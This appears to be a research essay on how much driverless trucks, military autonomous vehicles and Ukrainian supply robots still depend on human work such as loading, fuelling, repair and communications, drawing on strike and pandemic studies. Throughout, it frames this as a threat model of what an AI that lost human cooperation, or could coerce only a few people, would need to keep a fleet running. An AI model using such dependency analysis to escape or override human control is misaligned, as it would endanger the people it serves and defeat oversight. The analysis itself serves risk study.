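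Chips need careful handling, but delivering them takes few truck trips. A rack that holds 72 of NVIDIA's AI processors weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so a truck with a 20-tonne payload could carry 14 racks, or about 1,000 processors. Even if robots were scarce, an AI could assign one to unload them for a whole day.

Fuel delivery takes many more trips. At 6.5 miles per gallon, 200 trucks each driving 500 miles a day would burn about 15,400 gallons a day, or roughly two tanker loads. Every load is the same and the fittings can be standardized, so a fixed machine could handle each delivery. The dangers are spills and fire. US rules require a qualified person to attend a tanker while it loads or unloads flammable liquids such as petrol, and fuel yards normally take the same care with diesel. An electric fleet would not need these deliveries.

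Spare parts are hard for robots to handle because they vary so much. By the earlier estimate of tyre wear, a fleet of 200 trucks would need about nine new tyres a day. A trailer might hold 250, so one load a month would be enough. Tyres are all roughly the same shape, but the same warehouse also has to supply windscreens, hoses, bearings and wiring, and a robot that can lift a tyre may be very bad at handling a wiring harness. People deal with this variety so easily that it hardly appears in a carrier's accounts.

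Sand is easier to handle than any of these. It pours into a trailer from above and out through the bottom or a hose, and a little rough handling doesn't damage it. Success on the Detmar route is therefore good evidence about moving bulk materials, and perhaps fuel, but much weaker evidence about moving a mixed load of parts.

### Why are the people still there?

Operating records show where people work, but usually not whether a machine was tried in the job and failed. Aurora is an exception, because the reason for its observers is known. One sat in each truck for more than a year because a business partner was cautious, so a count of people on board would have understated the driving system's ability.

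Automating fuelling looks more like a question of price. In Aurora's pilots, the truck drives itself to the pump and truck-stop staff fill the tank. The company plans to send the staff automatic arrival notices so that they can secure, fuel and release the truck. It presents the existing network of truck stops as an advantage over robotaxi companies, which have to build their own depots. If a fill-up takes 15 minutes of a worker's time at $25 an hour, it costs about $6. A robot that cost $200,000 and lasted five years would have to fill about 18 trucks a day to match that cost per fill-up, before any repairs. No truck stop has close to that many driverless customers yet, so the lack of robots there is little evidence of whether they would work.

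The slow progress on automatic couplings is harder to interpret. Self-connecting couplings exist, but a carrier benefits only if its trailers have them too, and American fleets own roughly three trailers for every tractor. A human driver is also already there to connect the hoses at almost no extra cost. These are good commercial reasons for slow progress, but they also mean that nobody has much experience of how well automatic couplings work on ordinary trailers after years of mud, ice and bent fittings.

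Aurora is not yet at the stage of cutting depot wages. In the first quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $1 million, direct costs of $6 million and an operating loss of $244 million. A company in that position will assign its engineers to driving and leave people to handle the hoses. An AI that had lost human cooperation would have very different priorities, because one missing worker could hold up the whole load, however low that worker's wages had been.

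The Detmar route is probably the best place to watch for automated loading. Its trucks are meant to carry a pourable cargo between the same two sites almost around the clock, so the case for automating loading is stronger there than almost anywhere else. If people still open the hatches and connect the hoses there in a few years, cheap labour will be a less convincing explanation for why the work isn't automated.

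## Military trials and wartime use of autonomous supply vehicles

Armies have a stronger reason than trucking firms to build vehicles that need little outside help, because an enemy will try to cut off that help. The enemy can crater roads, jam radio and satellite signals, and attack drivers. The danger to drivers was the U.S. Army's first concern. Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan helped start its work on automating supply trucks, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Army has since dedicated some of its semi-autonomous trucks to drivers who died in service (U.S. Army, *Army autonomous vehicles dedicated to 88M fallen Soldiers*).

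A commercial operator can choose roads and weather its vehicles can handle and park them when conditions get worse, but an army has to deliver to wherever its soldiers are. Stopping is the usual safe response for a robotaxi, while a supply vehicle that stops near the front is an easy target. However, an army can send a vehicle slowly across a field with no pedestrians to hit, and can accept losing some of its vehicles. An AI that had lost human cooperation might accept such losses too.

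### Finding the way without satellites

A vehicle with no satellite signal and no detailed map still has to estimate its position and judge whether it can cross the ground ahead.

The simplest way to estimate position is odometry, which means adding up distance travelled. The vehicle measures this distance by counting wheel turns or by comparing successive camera images or laser scans. Wheels slip in mud, so errors in the wheel count build up.

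Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any outside reference, but their errors build up quickly. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the estimated position is wrong by about ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity puts the estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and about 1.8 km after ten. Designers therefore usually take distance mainly from odometry and direction from the rotation sensors. Over 20 km, a 1% distance error is still 200 metres, and a one-degree heading error puts the estimate about 350 metres to one side.

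Terrain matching can correct this drift. The vehicle compares the shapes around it, such as slopes, walls and trees, with a stored elevation model or aerial photograph to find the best fit. Hills change much more slowly than lane markings, so such a map could last for decades. The method works badly on a featureless plain or under deep snow. A vehicle can also record a route on its first trip and match later trips to that recording.

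A vehicle can judge the ground ahead without knowing where it is on Earth. In terrain classification, an onboard neural network labels each patch of ground, for example as gravel, grass, rock or water, and scores how difficult it is to cross. The planner then chooses the path with the lowest total score. Tall grass can resemble a wall in laser scans, and a deep puddle can resemble flat road in camera images.

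If everyone were gone, an AI might not need these methods at first. Positioning satellites broadcast their orbits and clock corrections, which ground stations update regularly. Without those updates, accuracy would probably decline over weeks or months. Hostile people, if any remained, could jam the signal in an area on the first day with fairly cheap equipment.

### From the Grand Challenge to RACER

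DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its first Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, in March 2004. Fifteen vehicles set off on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went farthest, covering a little over seven miles. In the second race, in October 2005, five of 23 vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. Stanford's car won in just under seven hours, averaging about 19 mph. A heavy Oshkosh military truck also finished, but took longer than the ten hours allowed.

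This was a large improvement in 19 months, but the vehicles had a lot of help. DARPA gave the teams a list of satellite-positioning waypoints shortly before the start, so the vehicles didn't have to find their own route. It also cleared the course and had a crew with a remote stop button follow each vehicle. The race showed that a vehicle could travel a long way on desert tracks without a driver, though it still depended on satellites.

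DARPA's RACER programme began in 2021 and aimed to produce driving software that works off-road on any suitably equipped vehicle, "independent of GPS or pre-mapped routes", according to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026). Autonomous military driving off-road had lagged behind autonomous driving on roads because the terrain is complex and vehicles have to cross it at useful speeds, according to DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency*.

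The most detailed published results come from RACER's third experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. HSToday reported that teams completed more than 55 driverless runs of roughly four to 11 miles each among rocks, bushes, ditches and trees. The vehicles reached about 25 mph but averaged 10 mph, covering a total of 246 miles in 24.6 hours.

RACER's manager said the teams had also reduced their interaction with the vehicles during runs, but did not say how often they still stepped in. That figure would give an off-road value for *H*, the average driving time between human rescues. Even one intervention in those 24.6 hours would suggest that the vehicles need help about once per day of continuous driving.

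RACER then moved to a 12-ton vehicle, which it tested in Texas (DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024)). In October 2025, Army engineers used that vehicle in a mine-clearing demonstration, and a month later soldiers sent smaller ones on long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise. DARPA said the soldiers had never had this capability before.

The most important claim for a fleet without people came from RACER's manager, who said that retraining the software for new terrain used to take weeks and now takes a day. If that is true, an AI could presumably keep its vehicles' software up to date as roads decayed, provided the vehicles sent back recordings. But the announcement also promotes the technology to private investors, and it omits how many runs failed and how much repair work the vehicles needed.

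### Convoys behind a crewed truck

The US Army took a less ambitious approach with its leader-follower supply convoys, in which soldiers drive the first vehicle and uncrewed trucks follow. These convoys resemble the highway convoys tested in China. The leader sends its path by radio, and each follower uses its own sensors to stay on that path and keep its distance. The soldiers in front choose the route and judge whether the ground is safe, so the followers need much less intelligence than a fully autonomous truck.

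The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes a goal of having three soldiers in one armoured vehicle lead nine fully loaded trucks, though the technology at the time allowed four. If each truck would otherwise have carried two soldiers, nine driverless trucks would take 18 people off the road. A similar system would be valuable to an AI that could pay or coerce only a few people, because one crew could move nine loads.

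The Army launched its leader-follower demonstration in 2017. Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* reported that one transport company had 60 trucks with the equipment, and that soldiers and engineers completed more than 3,000 miles of testing with two versions of the software at a large exercise. Forterra sells such systems, and the mileage total is of little use without a record of how often a soldier had to step in.

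FW MAG's *US Army awards prototype contracts for autonomous transport vehicles* reported that the programme had closed by 2023 without giving the Army a system ready for operations. The Army turned to commercial technology instead. The successor programme, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, started with three contractors in December 2023, according to slides in NDIA (2024). The contractors were to add driving software to trucks with electronic controls and work towards full autonomy in steps. The Army expects the trucks to raise a transport company's output by 50%.

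The schedule has moved several times. By early 2025 the Army had narrowed the field to two firms and hoped to have trucks in service as soon as 2027, budgets permitting (Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025)). Before choosing a winner, it expected its first prototypes in early fiscal 2028 (Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*). It then chose Carnegie Robotics and moved that date up to mid-fiscal 2027, or around spring 2027 (Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*).

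These delays may have causes other than the trucks' ability to drive. Lesia Bidochko, a researcher on Ukraine's drone economy, notes in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) that two other American robot programmes stalled because of cost or survivability. The Army also buys equipment slowly. But after nearly a decade of work on these trucks, it has no record of running them routinely in large numbers, so their reliability over months of service is unknown.

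The trucks do have one feature that would be useful to an AI running a fleet. The Army's Palletized Load System truck has a hydraulic arm that pulls a loaded platform onto the truck, so the driver can load it from the cab without a forklift. Loading and unloading took two of the six hours of human work in the earlier Dallas–Houston estimate. Somebody still has to stack the goods on the platform and tie them down.

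### Thirty thousand missions a month

Ukraine has used supply robots on a far larger scale than in any trial. Russian forces monitor the roads near the front so closely with drones that ordinary vehicles can no longer make most deliveries there. Trucks bring supplies to points in the rear, and small tracked or wheeled robots carry them the rest of the way.

Ukrainian ground robots completed 2,900 missions in November 2025, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*. The monthly total rose to 7,511 in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, or one mission every 85 seconds (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Between January and July 2026, the country placed orders for over 22,000 such machines (UNITED24 Media, *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*).

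Some units now depend on supply robots. One commander said they handled about 80% of the Third Army Corps' front-line logistics (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026). Bidochko reports that they made up to 90% of one regiment's deliveries.

The mission counts come from a system in which units submit proof of each successful mission and earn points to spend on equipment. The proof requirement makes it less likely that units invent missions on a large scale, but they still have a reason to log every short trip, and the system gives them no reason to record failures. We therefore can't calculate the share of missions that succeed from the total.

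Accounts also differ on the purpose and number of missions. An officer quoted by The Insider said 47% were for logistics and evacuation, whereas in the 3rd Assault Brigade the share was about 95%. The Insider reported more than 10,000 missions in April, while CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth* quoted the defence minister as saying there were more than 7,000. Missions have increased on any of these figures, but the figures vary too much for a calculation that needs a precise count.

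### Small loads, short trips, heavy losses

The Termit, a common robot model, carries around 200 kg. Supply routes through the most dangerous zone are now 15 to 20 km long, and robots typically travel at up to 15 km/h, according to Bidochko. One unit used a single Termit for 18 sorties in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move (Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*), or nearly five hours per sortie.

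These robots move very little freight by trucking standards. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 300 tons in January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier. If every load travelled 20 km, that is 6,000 tonne-kilometres in a month. One truck carrying 20 tonnes from Dallas to Houston does about 7,700 tonne-kilometres in four hours.

Loss rates vary widely. The Insider reported that supply robots near Pokrovsk survived an average of two sorties. In late 2025 one brigade was losing two to five robots a day, according to the chief executive of Tencore, which makes the Termit. With an average of two sorties per robot, the chance of one machine completing 18 in a row would be about one in 260,000, so the Termit that did so must have worked somewhere much safer.

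National totals also suggest that robot losses at Pokrovsk were unusually high. Ukrainian robots had completed more than 100,000 missions by 20 August 2026, according to Bidochko. If each robot had lasted two sorties, Ukraine would have lost 50,000 of them. It seems to have ordered only about 35,000 in 2025 and the first seven months of 2026 combined.

Neither side's losses are well established. Vivdych (2026) pointed out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that Ukraine reported hitting over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 alone, but its General Staff counted only 3,213 since 2022. Counts based on published photos and videos, by contrast, are too low. By 1 April they included 207 lost Ukrainian robots, but a single brigade losing two to five a day would lose that many in six to 15 weeks.

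Ukrainian units accept these losses because they would otherwise lose soldiers. One wounded man waited 33 days for rescue while the enemy destroyed six robots sent to fetch him. The seventh brought him back on a 64 km journey, 37 km of it on a wheel damaged by a mine. A commercial truck would have stopped after hitting the mine. A fleet can therefore get much more use out of damaged machines if they don't have to drive well, but people must keep supplying new ones. More than 280 Ukrainian companies develop ground robots.

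Military trials and wartime use provide the best evidence of how well a driverless fleet would keep running while people were trying to stop it. This evidence would be far too pessimistic for a fleet run by an AI whose opponents had no drones, or for a fleet in a world without people, where nobody would attack the vehicles.

### Who is driving?

A person usually drives these robots remotely, by video. There seems to be no published count of missions that robots drove by themselves. According to Bidochko, the head of Ark Robotics, another manufacturer, estimates that at most 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous, but this estimate also covers aerial drones. Most systems described as autonomous follow a preset path or avoid simple obstacles, and an operator makes the important decisions.

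The number of operators may still be fairly small. If all of October's missions had lasted as long as the Termit's, the robots would have been driven for about 154,000 hours. If each operator drove for 200 hours a month, about 770 could have done the work. The true number is surely higher, because crews wait, train and work in shifts, and other people fly the drones that watch the route.

Ground robots are becoming more autonomous. Tencore's AI KIT module detects when a robot has lost its radio link and satellite positioning, then continues with preprogrammed actions. According to Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026), combat units had received more than 20 modules by November, and the company had another 210 scheduled for delivery. Together, these modules would equip about 1% of the robots Ukraine ordered in seven months.

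The headline of that report refers to a claim by Tencore's chief executive, who cited a regimental commander's statistics, that the module had helped save more than 30% of the machines. The claim is plausible, since a robot that keeps moving is harder to hit than one waiting for a signal. But a fair test would compare them with similar robots without the module on the same routes, and neither man seems to have published such a comparison.

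In late November, a Ukrainian National Guard unit showed a robot that had covered almost 20 km with nobody steering. The soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser and built a 3D map (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The crew could then watch for mines and Russian drones instead of driving. Like commercial robotaxis, the robot relies on a stored map, but a new shell crater can make that map wrong the next day.

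Days later, Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reported what Tencore, the robots' maker, called the first operation of its kind in the world. Seventeen hours is impressive on any terrain, but this is the maker's account of a single successful mission. One success puts only a weak limit on the failure rate, since even a system that fails half the time has a 50% chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

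An AI that could interpret video and send steering commands could drive the robots remotely in place of human operators, and could presumably supervise many at once. It would then depend on its communication link to them.

### When somebody cuts the link

Ukrainian units switch among ordinary radio, fibre-optic cable, relay drones and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink has the longest reach, but it has trouble carrying continuous video from a ground robot. Vibration, rain and tree cover can disturb the connection, according to Space4Peace's *SpaceX Starlink internet isn’t fast enough for Ukraine’s combat robots*. A robot that loses its video can get stuck in a crater or on an open road.

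On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours because of a fault in its core software (Protz, *Starlink back online overnight*, 2025). Ukrainian forces flew combat missions without video, according to Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications*. A second outage hit the front that September (Euromaidan Press, *Frontline without internet*, 2025). During the July outage, a robot that relied only on Starlink and had no autonomy could have stood still for half of a five-hour mission.

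Deliberate communications cuts are more relevant to losing human cooperation. In February 2026, a block on unregistered Starlink terminals in Ukraine cut off most Russian units from the service. They went back to radio, which hills and Ukrainian jamming interrupt, and tried relays, escort drones and fibre-optic cable. Some operators had to stay close to their robots. A Ukrainian commander said in March that soldiers now accompanied many of the robots, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*.

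The loss of Starlink for Russia's ground robots may be the closest recorded case of people withdrawing a support system from a working fleet of ground vehicles and not restoring it. Not all the robots stopped. Their users replaced Starlink with a worse service and more human labour, which an AI without human helpers couldn't do. The evidence comes mostly from Russia's opponents, though a Russian drone developer also admitted that use of the robots had declined. He blamed bureaucracy and commanders' fear of losing expensive equipment, as well as the loss of Starlink.

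In October, SpaceX restricted Ukraine's military accounts without warning at the request of the White House, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), although one specialist it quoted didn't rule out a software fault. Connections began to drop above a certain speed, which varied between about 60 and 160 km/h over the first days (Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026)). On 24 October Ukraine reported stable links at over 400 km/h (EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starlink, Starshield Links Stable as Equipment Moves Above 400 Km/H* (2026)), but in November it reported new restrictions (SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026)).

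Ground robots travel at 15 km/h, far below any of these limits, so the limits presumably had little direct effect on them. But the provider could decide from another continent, within a day, which of its users' machines would keep working. An AI that relied on a network run by people could lose access to it just as suddenly.

### The work behind the front

The military vehicles avoid some of the dependencies of commercial trucks, but each kind keeps others:

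| Vehicle | Built road | Satellite positioning | Radio link | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial driverless truck | Needed | Useful | Not needed for most driving | Load, couple, fuel, inspect, repair |
| Grand Challenge vehicle, 2005 | Desert tracks were enough | Needed | Used for emergency stops | Prepare the vehicle, follow it, repair it |
| RACER vehicle | Not needed | Not needed | Apparently not needed for driving | Set the task, fuel, repair |
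| Leader-follower truck | Useful | Useful | Needed between trucks | Drive the lead vehicle, load, fuel, repair |
| Ukrainian supply robot | Not needed | Useful | Usually needed | Drive, load, charge, repair, replace |

The last column changes least, and there are few records of how long a military robot can go without this work. One exception is a Ukrainian robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position for 45 days in late 2025. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* says it was the only defender there but went for maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. The Insider wrote that its crew brought it back every evening. By either account, it worked for at most about two days at a time without people, and it spent much of that time waiting instead of driving.

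Robots now do some of the work of recovering damaged machines, but soldiers do the repairs. Ukraine's 93rd Brigade fits robots with towing gear to drag back other robots and with forks to pick up fallen drones. Wrecks also supply spare parts. An AI running a truck fleet would need something similar to clear a broken truck from a highway, and the brigade's robots are encouraging evidence that a fairly simple machine can do the job.

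An AI might use a swarm of small robots to avoid depending on highways. A 20-tonne truckload would take 100 trips at 200 kg each. If one trip in ten ended in the loss of a robot, an invented rate, delivering each truckload would mean losing ten robots, or about $300,000 at the $30,000 that one manufacturer charges. The robots couldn't carry some cargo, such as a rack of AI processors, which weighs seven times their payload. Somebody would also have to load and unload robots 100 times, instead of loading and unloading one truck. According to Bidochko, the Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists automated loading and unloading among the near-term priorities for these machines, which suggests that soldiers still do most of it by hand.

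## Strikes and mass absence: what stops when people withdraw their work

Russia's ground robots lost Starlink because somebody cut off a service. In a strike or a pandemic, the workers themselves are missing.

### Britain, September 2000

British farmers and hauliers who wanted lower fuel duty blocked their first oil refinery, at Stanlow in Cheshire, on 7 September 2000. According to Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report*, panic buying had spread across the country by 9 September. By 12 September protesters had blocked six of the eight refineries, and more than half of filling stations had shut. The Stanlow blockade ended on 14 September, but about 90% of stations were still empty the next day, and motorists heard that they might have to wait up to two weeks for fuel.

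Fuel ran out this fast partly because the oil companies kept small stocks and relied on frequent deliveries, and partly because of panic buying. Suppose a motorist uses a tank of petrol every two weeks and has half a tank left. Filling up early means buying a week's fuel. If every motorist does this on the same day, a station with enough petrol for three normal days runs out before half of its customers have filled up.

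Nobody seems to have published how many tanker drivers stayed away or why, so it is hard to tell how many were refusing to work. The home secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament that oil companies had logged 180 incidents of intimidation, and that managers and drivers had judged normal work unsafe (Hansard (2000)). He acknowledged that some drivers may have sympathised with the protesters. His opponents replied that the police had found the protests overwhelmingly peaceful, and Straw put the number of arrests at about two. Researchers at Keele University argued that the oil companies also stood to gain from lower duty.

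### Brazil, May 2018

Brazilian truck drivers began a ten-day national strike over diesel prices on 21 May 2018, according to Panoramas' *Trucker’s Strike Highlights Political Instability in Brazil* (2018). LAB's *Brazil* (2018) put the number of strikers at hundreds of thousands. The strikers also blocked highways, which stopped drivers who wanted to work, so the percentage of drivers on strike would be a poor measure of how much trucking stopped.

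Several major airports, including Congonhas in São Paulo, ran out of fuel in the first week of Brazil's 2018 truck drivers' strike, ch-aviation reported. Most filling stations had no fuel, nearly half of the buses in the largest cities stood idle, and meat plants stopped, according to The Intercept (2018). Hospitals cancelled non-essential surgery for lack of supplies. Cordonnier (2018) reported in *Truck Driver Strike in Brazil had a Huge Impact on the Economy* that Santos, one of the two main ports in southern Brazil, cut its loading to 30% of normal, and that some dockers walked out in support of the drivers.

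Farm animals starved because no feed arrived. LAB wrote of millions of chickens and pigs, while Panoramas put the loss at up to a billion chickens. The higher figure would be most of the country's flock, so it may be a count of birds at risk.

The president ordered security forces to clear the roads, and soldiers escorted fuel trucks to the airports. On 27 May the government offered cheaper fuel, but nearly 600 roadblocks remained in more than 20 states the next day, according to WorldAware's *Brazil* (2018). Industrial output that month had its largest fall since 2008, with 24 of 26 sectors down. The manager of the official survey attributed the fall mainly to the strike, which had cut off both raw materials and deliveries (IBGE, 2018).

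### The drivers left and everyone else stayed

Both cases are the reverse of the driverless question. Power stations, refineries and repair shops still had their workers, but goods ran out because nobody drove them. Driverless trucks might have prevented some of those shortages, but probably fewer than one would expect. They have no drivers to intimidate, but a person can still stop one by standing in front of it, and 600 roadblocks would have held them up too.

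If an AI lost human cooperation, its trucks could still drive, but nobody would load, fuel or repair them. The strikes don't show how long such trucks would keep running, but they do show that most workers can get little done when one group is missing. In Brazil, output fell even though most factory workers were still willing to work. Even if nine out of ten kinds of worker kept cooperating with an AI, the absence of the tenth might therefore stop its supply chain.

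People who withdraw their work can also choose whom the disruption affects. At some British blockades, protesters let through supplies they considered essential. People who refused to work for an AI could similarly let food lorries through and stop the AI's lorries.

The protesters misjudged whose work mattered, though. Straw pointed out that hospitals also depended on cleaners, cooks and receptionists, who needed petrol to get to work. The banks did better, because they got their armoured cash vans onto the government's priority fuel list, according to Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report final and conclusion*. An AI that could pay or coerce only a few people would also have to work out whose work matters.

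### Who has to turn up?

Governments have tried to work out what would stop if many people missed work during a pandemic. The most detailed American list of critical workers is in the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *The Prioritization of Critical Infrastructure for a Pandemic Outbreak* (2007). The council, which advises the president, wanted to determine which workers should get scarce vaccine first. It assumed that up to 40% of workers would be absent at the peak and that each wave would hit a community hard for six to eight weeks.

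Of the 518 surveys sent out, 29% were returned. Three sectors supplied 90% of the replies, so industry experts had to fill many of the gaps. The top tier included about 12.4 million workers, with 9 million in health care and emergency services and the other 3.4 million in all other sectors.

The electricity industry put only 50,000 of its 1.6 million workers in the top tier. These workers run power plants, control centres and substations, or repair lines after an outage. The industry expected that losing 40% of them, or 20,000 people, would seriously destabilise the supply. Another 325,000, many of them in maintenance, were in the lower tiers. Their absence would presumably matter more as the months went by.

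Some of the other numbers are much less reliable. The food industry called its own figure "admittedly contrived". The water industry counted 608,000 critical workers, while the Economic Policy Institute's *Essential workers by industry, 2019* lists about 108,000 essential ones, so the two must have defined the industry very differently. Each sector also had a reason to count generously, because the list was meant for deciding who got vaccine. And the council admitted it couldn't trace many of the less direct dependencies, such as the few firms that make chlorine for water treatment.

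*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate, for the first three months of a pandemic far deadlier and more contagious than COVID-19. The United States would need an estimated 27 million people at their workplaces to keep society functioning at a basic level, with a 90% interval of 14 to 48 million. Several of the researchers work at ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

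The estimate starts with 55 million "essential" workers and uses earlier studies to set the share it keeps, from a low of 25% to a high of 82%. A computer then draws many random values from that range. The low case keeps half of all essential energy workers, a fifth of those in transport and warehousing, and a tenth of those in most critical manufacturing. These round fractions are judgments, and nobody has tested whether an economy could run with only those workers.

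Most of those 27 million people would be feeding, treating or protecting other people. An AI would not need that work if everyone were gone, but if it relied on human workers, it would have to keep them fed. Mulhall and colleagues cite an estimate that yields of major crops would fall by 15–37% in the first year without industrial agriculture.

In the part of their study closest to the fleet question, the researchers estimated what it would take to keep the protective equipment industry running. About 17,000 Americans work in it. Somebody also has to deliver the masks and keep the phones and power on, so the researchers added 5–20% of postal workers and 5–20% of telecoms workers, which is about 37,500 more people even at the low end. Energy use came to only around half a percent of the national total, but they allowed for 1–10% of energy workers because a network serving fewer customers may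 not need proportionately fewer staff.

The same reasoning applies to trucks. By the earlier estimate, 200 driverless trucks on 240-mile trips would need about 500 people to load, couple, fuel and inspect them. If the fleet also depends on the national grid and phone network, those 500 could be a small part of the workforce it needs. A depot with its own solar panels would depend less on grid workers.

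### What the models predict

The National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center's *National Population, Economic, and Infrastructure Impacts of Pandemic Influenza with Strategic Recommendations* (October 2007) reports a simulation of a flu pandemic like that of 1918. Modellers at two American national laboratories estimated how many people would miss work because of illness, child care and fear, then fed these absence rates into models of each sector. They modelled the power grid in two ways and found disruption unlikely in both, even at the peak of the worst scenario. Utilities would need to ration power only if a single operator's absence was enough to idle a plant.

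This seems to conflict with the electricity industry's warning nine months earlier. The most likely explanation is that a grid can run on few people for a few weeks as long as nothing big breaks. The modellers left out any natural disaster during the pandemic. The DHS Office of Cyber and Infrastructure Analysis' *Pandemic Impacts to Lifeline Critical Infrastructure* (2015) describes that combination as the greatest risk to the grid, because utilities normally borrow repair crews from each other after a storm, and in a pandemic the neighbours might have none to lend.

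Railways have less room for absences. According to the same 2015 note, with 14% of workers absent at the peak, traffic could enter some of the largest rail yards faster than it left. The backlog would then grow until workers returned. In 2014 about two thirds of American coal travelled at least partly by rail, so a long enough rail failure could leave power plants short of coal.

Small specialised teams are another weak point. Mulhall and colleagues warn that energy companies could run out of control-room staff within a few weeks, because one infection can send a whole shift into quarantine. Suppose a control room has five crews, and every three days an infection sends another crew home for 14 days. All five are out 12 days after the first goes home, two days before it can return.

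COVID-19 was a much milder test. A third of American water utilities had staff shortages that affected their operations. Meat processing fell by as much as 40%, although total farm production fell by only 2.6% in 2020. Mulhall and colleagues report that short-staffed, tired data-centre teams had more outages, though a cloud with no staff at all might fail less often.

The table combines these findings. The worker numbers are the council's top-tier figures, except for water, where the council gives a range. The times come from the two strikes and the pandemic studies.

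| Sector | Who must turn up | Number in the US | How soon failure follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Plant and grid operators, substation technicians, line repairers | 50,000 | Unlikely from a flu pandemic alone; a few weeks if quarantine empties the control rooms |
| Oil and gas | Dispatchers, operators of key plants | 224,000 | Five days from the first refinery blockade until over half of Britain's filling stations had shut |
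| Trucking | Drivers and support staff for tankers and other special loads | 25,000 | Within a week at several Brazilian airports |
| Rail | Train drivers, maintenance staff | 31,000 | Yards start to back up once about 14% are absent |
| Communications | Network operators, repair crews | 396,000 | No collapse predicted; up to 14% of calls dropped in some places |
| Water | Plant operators, technicians | 108,000 to 608,000 | No good estimate; small utilities are most at risk |
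| Food | Farm, processing and delivery workers | 500,000 | Food processors can lose 10% of their labour for weeks to months |
| Health care | Doctors, nurses, hospital staff | 7 million | 7 to 10 weeks, or 3 to 6 if hospitals start nearly full |

The last column mixes very different failures, some of which would not happen in a world without people. Hospitals fill up mainly because more people are ill, and British drivers ran out of petrol partly because they panicked.

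### From 40% absent to everyone

None of these studies models everyone being absent, and scaling up their results wouldn't reliably show what would happen. Suppose a power plant has ten qualified operators and needs any five of them each day. If each is absent at random 14% of the time, the plant has enough operators on 99.9% of days. At 40% absence it has enough on 83% of days, and at 80% on only 3%. A sector can therefore look robust at the absence rates planners use and fail almost completely at twice those rates.

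In all these cases, people were also trying to restore the service. After the British protests, the army trained up to 1,000 soldiers to drive tankers. Pandemic planners expect staff to work longer shifts and hospitals to call in volunteers. American phone companies based some of their plans on lessons from strikes by their own workers. Strikers also usually want something the other side can give them, and they still have to live in the country they are disrupting. People who refused to work for an AI out of fear of it might hold out for much longer than ten days.

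An AI could fill in for some grid operators itself, but it would need robots to replace the line repairers who climb the poles. The electricity industry listed both among its 50,000 most critical workers but didn't give separate numbers, so we can't use its figure to estimate how many robots that would take.

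## Is the dependence a design choice or a deep constraint?

Strikes and pandemics show which workers an industry can't do without, but not why it depends on them. Sometimes a law or a cautious company requires a person. Sometimes a machine could do the job but costs more, or nobody has built one that can. Some work exists because tyres wear out and engines burn fuel. An AI that had lost human cooperation could ignore the law immediately, but its vehicles would still need new tyres and fuel.

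### Why people still do each job

This table gives the main reason for each kind of work and checks it against what has happened to real fleets.

| Work | Main reason people do it | Evidence for this | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming dark signals | Caution | Waymo cut the requests with a software update | No similar blackout has tested the update |
| Watching the live link | Law and caution | Makers choose what a vehicle does without a link | Some stuck vehicles really do need an answer |
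| Dispatch, maps, retraining | Cost and caution | Mostly software work, some of it already automatic | Dead servers need more than software |
| Charging | Cost | Robot arms plug in vehicles in pilots | Nobody has said who repairs the arms |
| Coupling, fuelling, loading | Cost for uniform cargo, missing capability for mixed parts | Self-connecting couplings and robot forklifts exist | Little experience with muddy, bent equipment |
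| Vehicle repairs, grid field work | Missing capability | Grid companies still send crews to substations | Ukrainian robots already tow broken ones |
| Replacing tyres, batteries and chips | Machines wear out | Every part has a limited life | Salvage and stockpiles can postpone the problem for years |

Caution is the easiest reason to confirm, because a company can drop a precaution and see what happens. Aurora didn't have to invent anything to remove the observers from its cabs. It did so when it switched to another maker's tractors, and the trucks kept driving without them.

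Cost is harder to confirm as a cause of the dependence, because unreliable machines are also expensive. Suppose a charging robot jams once in 100 attempts, and each visit from a technician costs $200. The jams add only $2 to the average charge, which a company might willingly pay. But with no technician, a depot with one robot and ten trucks that each charge once a day would run for only about ten days before a jam stopped charging. A robot can therefore be reliable enough to replace most of a depot's staff but still too unreliable to run the depot alone.

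The main reason to think robots cannot keep a truck fleet in repair is that there seems to be no public record of them doing it. However, few companies have had a reason to try while they could hire mechanics.

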